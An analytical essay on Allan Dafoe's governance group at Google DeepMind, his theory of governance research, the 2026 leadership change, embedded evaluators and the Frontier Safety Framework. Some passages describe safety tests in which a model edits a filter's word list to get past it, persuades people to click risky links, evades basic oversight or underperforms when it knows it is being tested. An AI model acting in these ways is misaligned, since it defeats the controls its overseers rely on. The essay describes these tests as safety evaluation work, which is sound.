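# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance group: the case for governance research inside an AI developer

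## What is the group, and how does Allan Dafoe think governance research does good?

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, leads a small group of researchers there who work on AI governance, meaning the norms, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. They study what the most capable models may soon be able to do and which rules and institutions would suit those models, and they advise the company's executives. In a September 2020 essay, written the year before he joined the company, Dafoe explained why he thinks this kind of research does good.

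Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page, he worked on peace between great powers. He became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre that began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. In 2021 he left for DeepMind, to be nearer to the decisions he hoped to influence. He had already informally advised Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026. That month, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Hassabis would become its chair. Dafoe is still an affiliate of GovAI, but GovAI's *Team* page does not list him as a board member.

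In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe divided the group's work into three areas. "Frontier" in their names is close to a technical term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

- Frontier safety: testing models for dangerous capabilities (abilities that could enable severe harm), forecasting when such capabilities will arrive, and working out how to reduce the risk. The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, came out of this work.
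- Frontier governance: advice on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, mainly with safety in mind.
- Frontier planning: trying to foresee what will matter on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and advising Google and the wider world accordingly.

The group has had three names. DeepMind first recruited for it as the Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, in a notice that vishal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The *Allan Dafoe* page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) still lists him as that team's lead. By July 2024 Dafoe described himself as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and Google DeepMind advertised jobs under that name in September 2024. The latest name, Frontier Strategy and Governance, appears in two job advertisements, Google DeepMind's *Researcher,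 Frontier Strategy & Governance*, from March 2026, and Google's *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind*, posted on 25 July 2026. GovAI's team page, which has a 2026 copyright date, gives Dafoe's title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. The Oxford Martin School's page and GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* profile still give his older title, most likely because nobody has updated them.

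The replacement of "Safety" with "Strategy" may reflect a change in the group's work. The 2024 advertisement listed evaluating dangerous capabilities and helping to build the Frontier Safety Framework first among the group's tasks. The March 2026 advertisement covers research, briefings for senior leaders and strategic initiatives, and doesn't mention capability tests. Google has also advertised for a separate team leader for risk modelling under the framework (*Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*). Some of the testing work is probably now done elsewhere, though job advertisements are weak evidence of how a company is organised. Public affairs is certainly a separate job, held by Owen Larter, who heads frontier policy and public affairs at DeepMind and discussed how it handles frontier governance on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

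### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* (2020) mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future. They worry most about existential risk, which means human extinction or any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Dafoe wanted them to prepare for fairly conventional kinds of AI development as well as dramatic ones, and he described three ways to picture what is coming.

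The superintelligence perspective focuses on preparing for one AI agent, or a few, with cognitive abilities vastly beyond any human's. It is most applicable if AI starts to improve itself and pulls ahead quickly. People could then lose control of the agent. Dafoe cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose aims diverge from people's) and 1 in 6 from all causes together. This perspective raises two governance problems. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race will cut corners on safety, and whoever wins must settle who controls the superintelligence and who shares in the proceeds. Dafoe calls the second problem constitution design.

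The ecology perspective has no such central agent. Dafoe imagines many kinds of AI systems around the world, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations, that together, or with people, outdo unaided humans at tasks that matter. He takes one version from Eric Drexler, who expected many narrow services, each superhuman at its own job. Another comes from Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace humans from the economy without a moment when a superintelligence takes over. The view has advocates at Google today. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can.

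Finally, AI may be a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Even quite mundane AI could then cut labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in a few firms, shift military power and weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought this view was closest to what most economists and policy analysts believe.

How people picture AI affects where they look for danger. Analysts usually sort AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does unintended harm that its developers could have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, someone close to the harm could have stopped it. Dafoe adds structural risk, which arises from the situation actors are in. His example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to name a person whose better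 behaviour would have prevented any of these.

Competition is the structural force that has concerned Dafoe most, and his interest in it goes back to his doctoral work on whether anyone controls technological change. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door, and it is "military economic competition that forces us through". In the essay he argues that intense rivalry will push decision-makers to sacrifice some of anything people value, not just safety, if doing so gives them an advantage.

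A reader objected to this in the comments on the Future of Humanity Institute version of the essay, arguing that competition often improves safety because buyers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and that the trouble with AI is that an unsafe system harms third parties who never bought it. Dafoe answered with a model. Let p(x, y) be a developer's chance of winning when it invests x in winning and its rival invests y. Competitive pressure is the slope of p in x, for a fixed y. The slope is flat in a lottery, or when one side is so far ahead that more effort changes nothing. It can be steep when rivals are level and effort improves performance. Each side then moves resources into winning and away from other things, including safety work that doesn't help it win.

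Dafoe granted the reader that harm to third parties makes matters much worse, but argued that racing wastes resources even if the racers bear all the risk themselves. Bidders similarly waste money in an auction where everyone pays, win or lose. Each side's gain in its chance of winning is the other's loss, so together they invest more in winning than is good for society. I think Dafoe has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether racing is wasteful only when it harms third parties.

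A single developer therefore cannot remove the pressure by being careful on its own, which is awkward for anyone who plans to do good by advising just one.

The three pictures call for different work. If the main danger is superintelligence arriving soon, a few organisations matter enormously, and the best use of effort is to help the most likely developers build a sound culture, safety expertise and a sensible organisational structure. If the danger lies in an ecology of systems or a general purpose technology, the risks and the chances to reduce them are spread across society. Governments, markets and armies then matter as much as laboratories, and the field needs economists and scholars of international relations alongside computer scientists. Dafoe gave weight to all three pictures and was very unsure which dynamics would prove critical, so he favoured a broad portfolio of work. He wanted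 the field to be a "metropolis" with dense links to other disciplines, and warned against letting it become isolated.

Dafoe admits that giving most subjects some weight makes it harder to choose among them. Another commenter doubted that the subjects belonged in one category, since advising a crash programme to build superintelligence has little in common with protecting equality in an economy full of ordinary AI. Someone replied that the expertise overlaps and that a young field should not specialise before it knows which problems are most pressing. That was a fair defence in 2020, but it weakens as the field ages. Dafoe (2022) again called for an expansive scope in *AI Governance*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. But his own next job, at one of the most likely developers, fits the superintelligence picture best.

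### Assets now, decisions later

Whatever the topic, Dafoe needed an account of how research changes anything. His asset-decision model has two stages. At some point a person with power will make a decision that matters; it could be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat, an activist or an AI researcher. Research done beforehand builds assets that help that person to decide well. He lists these:

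- solutions to technical problems
- insight into strategy
- agreement about what the risks are
- a more cooperative outlook
- advisers who are able and mean well
- the standing and contacts that get those advisers a hearing

People who hold what Dafoe calls the product model focus mainly on the written answers research produces. He thinks this suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as COVID-19 vaccine research, where the goal is a usable vaccine. Researchers help sustain this view because funders want a concrete story about results and researchers' careers depend on publications.

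Dafoe prefers a field-building model. He estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product. On this model, research draws people with varied expertise into the subject and makes them more competent at it. It gives authority to people who think carefully about long-term risks, widens the field's recruiting network, and lets senior researchers train, vet and place junior ones. He adds in a footnote that the written product accounts for more of the value in technical AI safety, though still less than half.

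The 80% is Dafoe's judgement about the field at the time, and he gives no count or method behind it. In another footnote he says that the product model fits better as governance problems become clearer and more urgent and need a written solution. The extreme case would be drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even there he expects the drafters' unwritten knowledge to be critical. By his reasoning, the share outside the written product should have fallen since 2020, because AI companies now write detailed safety policies, and his group helped to write Google's.

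He also thinks that concentrating on good research products may still be the way to build the field. Similarly, governments award grants for basic science on the merits of the research, and they justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses that come with it.

### Nuclear control in 1945 and 1946

Dafoe considers international control of AI one of the most important problems in the field, but he thinks any plan for it written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". He bases this view on the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War.

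Early foresight about atomic bombs did some good. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined such bombs and sketched what they would do to world politics. This helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, to see before the weapon existed that without global control there would be a catastrophically dangerous arms race, and to act on that knowledge.

Wells could not have supplied the plan, because by 1945 the chances of control depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, technical details of how to build and control the bomb, the rules of the new United Nations, and the temperaments of Truman and Stalin. Individuals mattered a good deal. In Dafoe's telling, the most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost caused it to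 fail. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

Dafoe concludes that the world needed experts on many subjects who were already available, could apply their knowledge to the diplomatic problem of the moment, and had trusted access to those with power "in the room". He expects AI to require an even wider range of expertise, because both the technology and the politics are more uncertain.

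The history supports Dafoe's point about plans better than his point about access. Bush and Oppenheimer had a good deal of access, and control failed anyway. Groves had expertise, standing and even more access, and he used them in ways that did harm. In a footnote, Dafoe blames him for spreading the false belief among American decision-makers that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, which he could do because he monopolised the information about weapons and the world's nuclear supplies. Dafoe's list allows for this by specifying competent, well-motivated advisers, but an outsider may not be able to tell which advisers those are until the decision has gone well or badly.

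### What would count against the theory

The theory is hard to refute because prestige, trust and access are hard to measure. A supporter could credit an AI company's good decision to an adviser's years of preparation, and could explain a bad one by saying that the adviser lacked standing, the field needed more people, or the moment everyone was preparing for hasn't come yet. The researchers' daily work also provides little evidence, since people who believe in field-building and people who believe in written products would both try to write good papers.

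Some of these assets can be seen in people's careers. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, went on to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser on AI to the prime minister. GovAI lists four affiliates who work at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe. A field-building model would predict careers like these, but so would the simpler explanation that able people who enter a fast-growing field early tend to get good jobs in it. It is also hard to tell from a job title which decisions its holder changed.

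Dafoe also had a stake in the answer, because he was running a research centre and his theory implies that a centre can be well worth funding even when its papers change nothing directly. At least one funder held a similar view. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written by a grantmaker, lists scholarships, career advice and professional networks among the things worth supporting, along with training and advice for people who might later affect how advanced AI turns out. But the grantmaker belonged to the same longtermist community as Dafoe, so their agreement adds little independent support.

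Dafoe may still be right. Testing his view would require claims specific enough to be proven wrong, which would identify a decision, the people who made it, and some reason to believe they would have decided otherwise without the research. The group's current remit makes such claims easier to make, because Google DeepMind asks its researchers for work with "a meaningful impact on executive decision-making". The claims are harder to check, because much of that work consists of briefings and memos for readers inside the company.

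## Why do this work inside a company that builds frontier AI?

GovAI was doing well when Dafoe left it in 2021, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, asked why he had gone. Dafoe replied that his informal advice to Hassabis and to Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, could do a lot of good, and that he expected it to do more if he worked there. His explanation comes down to four claims:

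- At pivotal moments in history, a lot depends on the behaviour, ideas and character of a few people.
- Hassabis and DeepMind are very likely to influence how AGI develops.
- An employee understands the company's decisions better than an outsider can, and gets to advise many more of the people who make them.
- Hassabis and Legg are worth strengthening. Dafoe considers them safety-conscious, aware of the stakes, wise, and able to build what they set out to build. He cares about ability because well-meaning people with "clumsy hands" can still do harm.

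The first claim carries over from the 2020 essay, but the four claims together don't show that Dafoe should have moved. For that, he also had to gain more by working inside than he lost in independence and in the work he could have done at GovAI. He didn't make this claim to Wiblin, and it may be the hardest to establish.

### Individuals and competition

Dafoe's doctoral work gives strong reason to doubt that a few people can decide how a technology turns out. He began his PhD at Cornell, in a department that studied technology in detail, through its designers and their disagreements. He learned there that technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society with it, was a straw man that no serious scholar defended. Dafoe still wanted to explain patterns that seemed to hold whatever anyone decided. Germany and Japan, for example, returned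 to their earlier paths of economic growth within a decade of the Second World War. He concluded that history is not just the sum of people's efforts, because the system they are trying to change may counteract them just as strongly.

The mechanism he proposed was selection through military and economic competition. A community can choose an unusual way of life, but it needs resources to survive and must eventually compete for them. If a rival adopts a more effective technology, the community must adopt it too or lose ground. Wars are rare, so a scholar of daily life seldom sees this happen. Much of the pressure works through people who foresee the threat and adjust early.

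Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what his cannons could do to the shore, and said he would come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. The Japanese had made a real choice about guns, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left them alone.

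Wiblin pointed out that Japan, protected by the sea, could fall far behind before anyone forced it to change. An AI developer far ahead of its rivals would have some of the same freedom, and a cautious leader could use it. Google had no such lead in the summer of 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. The testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of several competitors.

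Dafoe's reasoning about pivotal individuals also has a problem. He told Wiblin that scholars who study events up close are much more likely to conclude that people and their ideas matter, while those who study long periods tend to find structural causes. He draws his lesson about who was in the room from close-up histories of crises, so by his own account we would expect him to reach that conclusion.

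Dafoe thinks both kinds of scholar can be right. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom explain ripples by wind and thrown rocks while others explain tides by the Moon. Perhaps competition makes it nearly certain that somebody will build AGI, but individuals still decide a great deal about when and how. Dafoe gives the example of seat belts, which don't depend on the engine and could in principle have been ready before cars became common instead of decades afterwards.

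He therefore advises anyone hoping to shape history to put effort where it has high leverage and lasting effects, and to avoid places where the structure will cancel it out. The start of a large investment is a good time to act, because sunk costs and accumulated expertise make it harder to change course later. This makes his two views consistent, but it doesn't show that an executive's office at a leading AI company, where competition is unusually intense, is a high-leverage place.

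Dafoe also thinks safety researchers should look for work that the market would not do in time, a test that is awkward for his own job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came from researchers who were worried about AGI. But companies needed something like it to make their chatbots useful, and Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived perhaps two years later.

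By the same test, an in-house adviser achieves little by recommending precautions that Google would take anyway to protect its products. Advice to give up some advantage would make a difference, but Dafoe's theory predicts that executives will find it the hardest to follow. One way around this is to address the competition itself by helping the company reach agreements with rivals and governments. Dafoe told Wiblin that global coordination is almost necessary and sufficient for AI to go well, though he admitted this was a strong version of the claim.

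### The change of leadership in August 2026

Dafoe also bet on particular people. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini's development and frontier research.

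In memos to staff, neither of which mentioned Legg, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a gain for long-term thinking. Pichai wrote that Hassabis could now give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis said he wanted time for "the big picture" and would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and working with Pichai on AGI strategy.

Three Google DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* also describes employees who saw Kavukcuoglu's lesser title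 as a sign that the unit matters less within Google.

Both readings could be right, because they concern different decisions. Hassabis can now only advise the people who decide whether to delay a Gemini model. He may have more time to work on what Google should say to governments about AGI, and as much standing as before, but this is uncertain because he also told staff that he would be doing more at Isomorphic.

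The change weakens Dafoe's claim about Hassabis more than his claim about working inside the company. An informal adviser who knew only Hassabis and Legg would have lost much of his access to operational decisions on 5 August. Dafoe had said that a job at the company would let him reach many other decision-makers. If he reached them in his first five years, he had some protection against a change at the top. It is not publicly known whether Kavukcuoglu listens to the group.

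The claim about character is harder to assess. Dafoe praised Hassabis and Legg in a public interview while working for their company, so his praise is weak evidence, even if it was sincere. But Axios reported that many people also thought Hassabis would be a good steward of Google's ambitions as AI grew more powerful. Even so, an adviser who strengthens a good leader can't control how long that leader stays in charge.

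Competition may have affected that too. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, suggested that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research directions. If that helped cause the change, competition affected who made the decisions as well as what they decided. But Google did not attribute the move to delayed models, and Hassabis described it as his own decision.

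Kavukcuoglu may turn out to be just as careful. He has been at DeepMind for 13 years. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he said its mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". He also said his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap, and called for "absolute intention and velocity". A first memo to staff is poor evidence of how he will act when safety and speed conflict.

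### What outsiders can now see

In 2021 Dafoe had good reason to think he needed a job at DeepMind to understand its decisions, because as an informal adviser he depended largely on what Hassabis and Legg told him. By the end of 2026, some outsiders could see much more of what happened inside two of DeepMind's main competitors.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like" access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to study the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. It compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks.

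OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

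Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

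The evaluators' case for this access supports Dafoe's point about inside knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because the model may do harm earlier, while the company is using it internally, and because the danger depends partly on the company's procedures and monitoring. But evaluators can now get some of this inside knowledge without joining the company's staff.

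Outside evaluators may not be able to publish everything a company shows them. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

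Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

Before these arrangements began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close socially to AI companies' staff to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The point about authority is strong, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners the way Anthropic could dismiss METR. But it applies at least as strongly to a company's own governance team.

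Google does not appear to have announced an equivalent. It took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had, but it was temporary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models more trustworthy. The project may well improve the tests, but it won't show outsiders how Google's executives weigh the results.

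So Dafoe's claim about inside knowledge is still more true of Google than of Anthropic or OpenAI. Embedded evaluators also do a different job from Dafoe's. They check what a company says about its models and safeguards, and access to a training run does not let them take part in discussions about which regulations the company should support.

Employees are not always part of that discussion either. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he tried and failed to stop Google's Pentagon contract from inside the company. Turner was not a governance adviser, and Dafoe may get a better hearing because of his position. But if access depends on position, joining the company was only part of what Dafoe needed.

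### Miles Brundage's choice

Miles Brundage, whose job at OpenAI was much like Dafoe's, left the company in October 2024 to work on policy outside the industry. In more than six years at OpenAI, he led its policy research and finally served as senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising the executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Dafoe mentions him among the people who came through GovAI.

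Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving partly because OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he found it hard to write about all the subjects he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write OpenAI's rules himself, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI while working closely with its people every day, and was sure he hadn't fully succeeded. He thought outsiders had good reason to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in the industry.

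Brundage's remaining reason for leaving was that, after several years as an adviser, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He believed he could do more from outside to help the world get ready for AGI, including on the regulation of OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI then divided his AGI Readiness team among other parts of the company.

Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. If a director could be rebuked for this, an employee had reason to be careful. Both cases come from OpenAI, so they don't establish how Google treats its researchers.

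Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems, but thought there was enough public information to make a case for urgent action. He also expected the case to be more persuasive from outside the industry, because people often dismiss such warnings from industry as hype. Dafoe gives a lot of weight to what an adviser knows and whom he can reach. Brundage's experience suggests that being believed outside the company also matters, and that working inside it can make this harder.

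Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that GovAI had done even better since he left, and gave much of the credit to Ben Garfinkel, who now runs it. If so, his departure harmed work outside the company less than the loss of a founding director might suggest, which supports his case for moving. But he was already advising Hassabis and Legg without pay, so the benefit of the move is only what he could achieve as an employee beyond what he would have achieved as an informal adviser. He gave Wiblin no example of a decision that turned out differently because he was inside.

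Although Brundage left OpenAI, he still recommended it to most people who could work there, especially on safety and security, and said the company needed some people inside to push for good policy positions. But he thought some kinds of policy research were better done elsewhere. By that standard, Dafoe's private advice to executives is a good reason to be at Google DeepMind, while it is harder to justify doing research there on how governments should regulate companies like Google.

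## Has the group's work changed what Google does?

Strong evidence of the group's influence would be a decision that put Google at a disadvantage, such as delaying a model or refusing a contract, and that someone can trace to the group's work. A decision that only matches the group's advice is weak evidence. The group's tests for dangerous capabilities are the best place to look, because Google has published the research, the policy that grew out of it and some results of applying the policy.

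### From tests to policy

Dafoe was heavily involved in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which reported how Gemini 1.0 performed in four areas. He gave 80,000 Hours its overall scores out of 5:

- persuasion and deception: 3
- self-proliferation, meaning the tasks a model would have to do to set up new copies of itself: 2
- cybersecurity: between 1 and 2
- self-reasoning, meaning how well a model understands its own situation and can change it to reach a goal: around 1 or 2

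In one self-reasoning test, the model had to write an email containing certain words, but a filter blanked some of them out. The model could look through a mock directory, where a file listed the filtered words. To succeed, it had to detect that it was failing, find the file and delete the words from the list. Another test asked about two historical events, one of them too recent to be in the training data, and allowed a single web search. A model that could identify the limits of its knowledge would use the search on the recent event. The persuasion tests used human subjects. In one, researchers checked whether the model could get a person to click on a link that, in real life, might have led to a virus.

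Dafoe called the 5-point scale "very subjective", though the scores behind it were more quantitative. A low score is also reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Google's Project Zero, a security research group, found that models did much better on cyber tasks when they had tools and space to reason. Dafoe said it often takes months of experimenting to discover everything a model can do.

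The researchers also hired superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate when models would reach particular scores. Dafoe found their forecasts thoughtful and reasonable, but that doesn't show they were right. He himself could imagine significant cyber capabilities arriving within 6 to 18 months, and later Gemini models suggest he was about right.

The research soon became company policy, and this step is well documented. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the policy built on this research, and they credited Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the work across the company.

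The policy is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards. To set one, Google works out the main ways in which a model could cause such harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It tests later versions again if they are meaningfully more capable.
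2. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. If a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far away and the risk acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the critical level, Google develops safeguards, such as monitoring and user verification, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. Staff then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
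4. An internal body, which Google calls only "the appropriate governance function", decides whether to accept that risk before the model goes out.

Google has revised the policy three times:

- The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.
- The February 2025 version also addressed deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).
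- Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version in September 2025. It added a critical level for harmful manipulation and widened the oversight of models used inside the company, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* explains.
- In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, raised its recommended security for several kinds of misuse, and briefly described its internal governance.

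Some of the additions to the Framework resemble the 2024 tests. Gemini 1.0 scored highest on persuasion, but the first version of the Framework had no threshold for it. Google added one 16 months later and still calls it exploratory. The April 2026 version also has a tracked level for models that can discover useful details of their setting and get around basic oversight, abilities much like those the email test measured. Dafoe co-wrote the first announcement but not the one in September 2025, so the group may have contributed less to the later versions.

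*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, judged the latest version of the framework an improvement, but found its governance section thin and said Google still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. People outside Google can't tell from the policy who makes the final decision, or whether Dafoe's group can object to it.

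Competition also weakens the policy. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. This is a sensible way to estimate the harm from one more model, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for every company that reasons this way. Google acknowledges that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Dafoe's theory predicts that a policy written by one competitor will have this kind of exception.

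### Gemini 4 Argon

A model can reach a threshold and trigger the process without Google visibly giving anything up. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that this model reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, and that Google kept its mitigations active.

Gemini 4 Argon is a better candidate for a decision in which Google gave something up. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that at the start of October 2026, Google withheld the model, its most powerful, from the public and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also offered the US government early access. Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over from Hassabis less than two months earlier, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

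The slower release probably hurt Google, because it had trailed its competitors and missed release dates over the summer. The harm was limited, since Gemini 4 was publicly available by early December. Still, Kavukcuoglu accepted the delay despite his focus on the Gemini roadmap.

It is harder to say how much credit the group deserves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the Framework closely. Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for cyber, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and used independent external testing in each area. It also examined whether the model could tell that it was being tested and might underperform on purpose, which could make any low score misleading. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. Without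 the group's research, Google would probably have asked different, or at least less developed, questions about Argon.

But Google might have restricted the model anyway. Dafoe had said that Google usually releases models in stages, first internally, then to a growing number of trusted testers, and then to the public. Google also had an obvious interest in not supplying the tool for a major cyber-attack. No public account of the decision says what the group advised, or that an executive changed course because of that advice. Argon is good evidence that Google uses the group's methods, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome.

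### Promises to governments

Dafoe's own evidence of influence includes the voluntary AI safety commitments that Google and other companies made to the White House in 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "very impressed" by how seriously Google took them. He said staff listed every commitment, spelled out what each one meant, and set up work to meet it "to a very significant extent". He also said the Frontier Safety Framework was not "cheap talk" and could later become a standard that significantly constrained the industry.

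His group directly helped set up a safety research fund connected with the Frontier Model Forum, where frontier AI companies work on shared safety standards. It is easier to credit the group with the fund than with the Argon decision. But paying for safety research is cheap for a company of Google's size, and the fund doesn't restrict what Google builds or sells.

Two months after the interview, Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro cast doubt on Dafoe's account of the commitments. Google had made the model available to the public without publishing its model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Google also wouldn't tell Fortune whether it had submitted the model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain. Sandra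 Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety later.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) a week later, on 16 April. In it, the company said it would release a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with the first "coming soon". A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card meagre and worried that the policy might leave out specialised versions of a model, which can behave differently from the original.

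Google later published results. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on chemical and biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus got a high rating, while DeepSeek had reported nothing for its R1 model.

Google's position makes some sense for a limited trial, but anyone could use this preview, and people needed the safety information when they started using it. The episode shows that Google put releasing the model ahead of publishing the test results, though not that it skipped the tests. That priority is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's description of a company working to meet each commitment. Google did better with Argon, publishing the safety report within weeks of the first restricted release.

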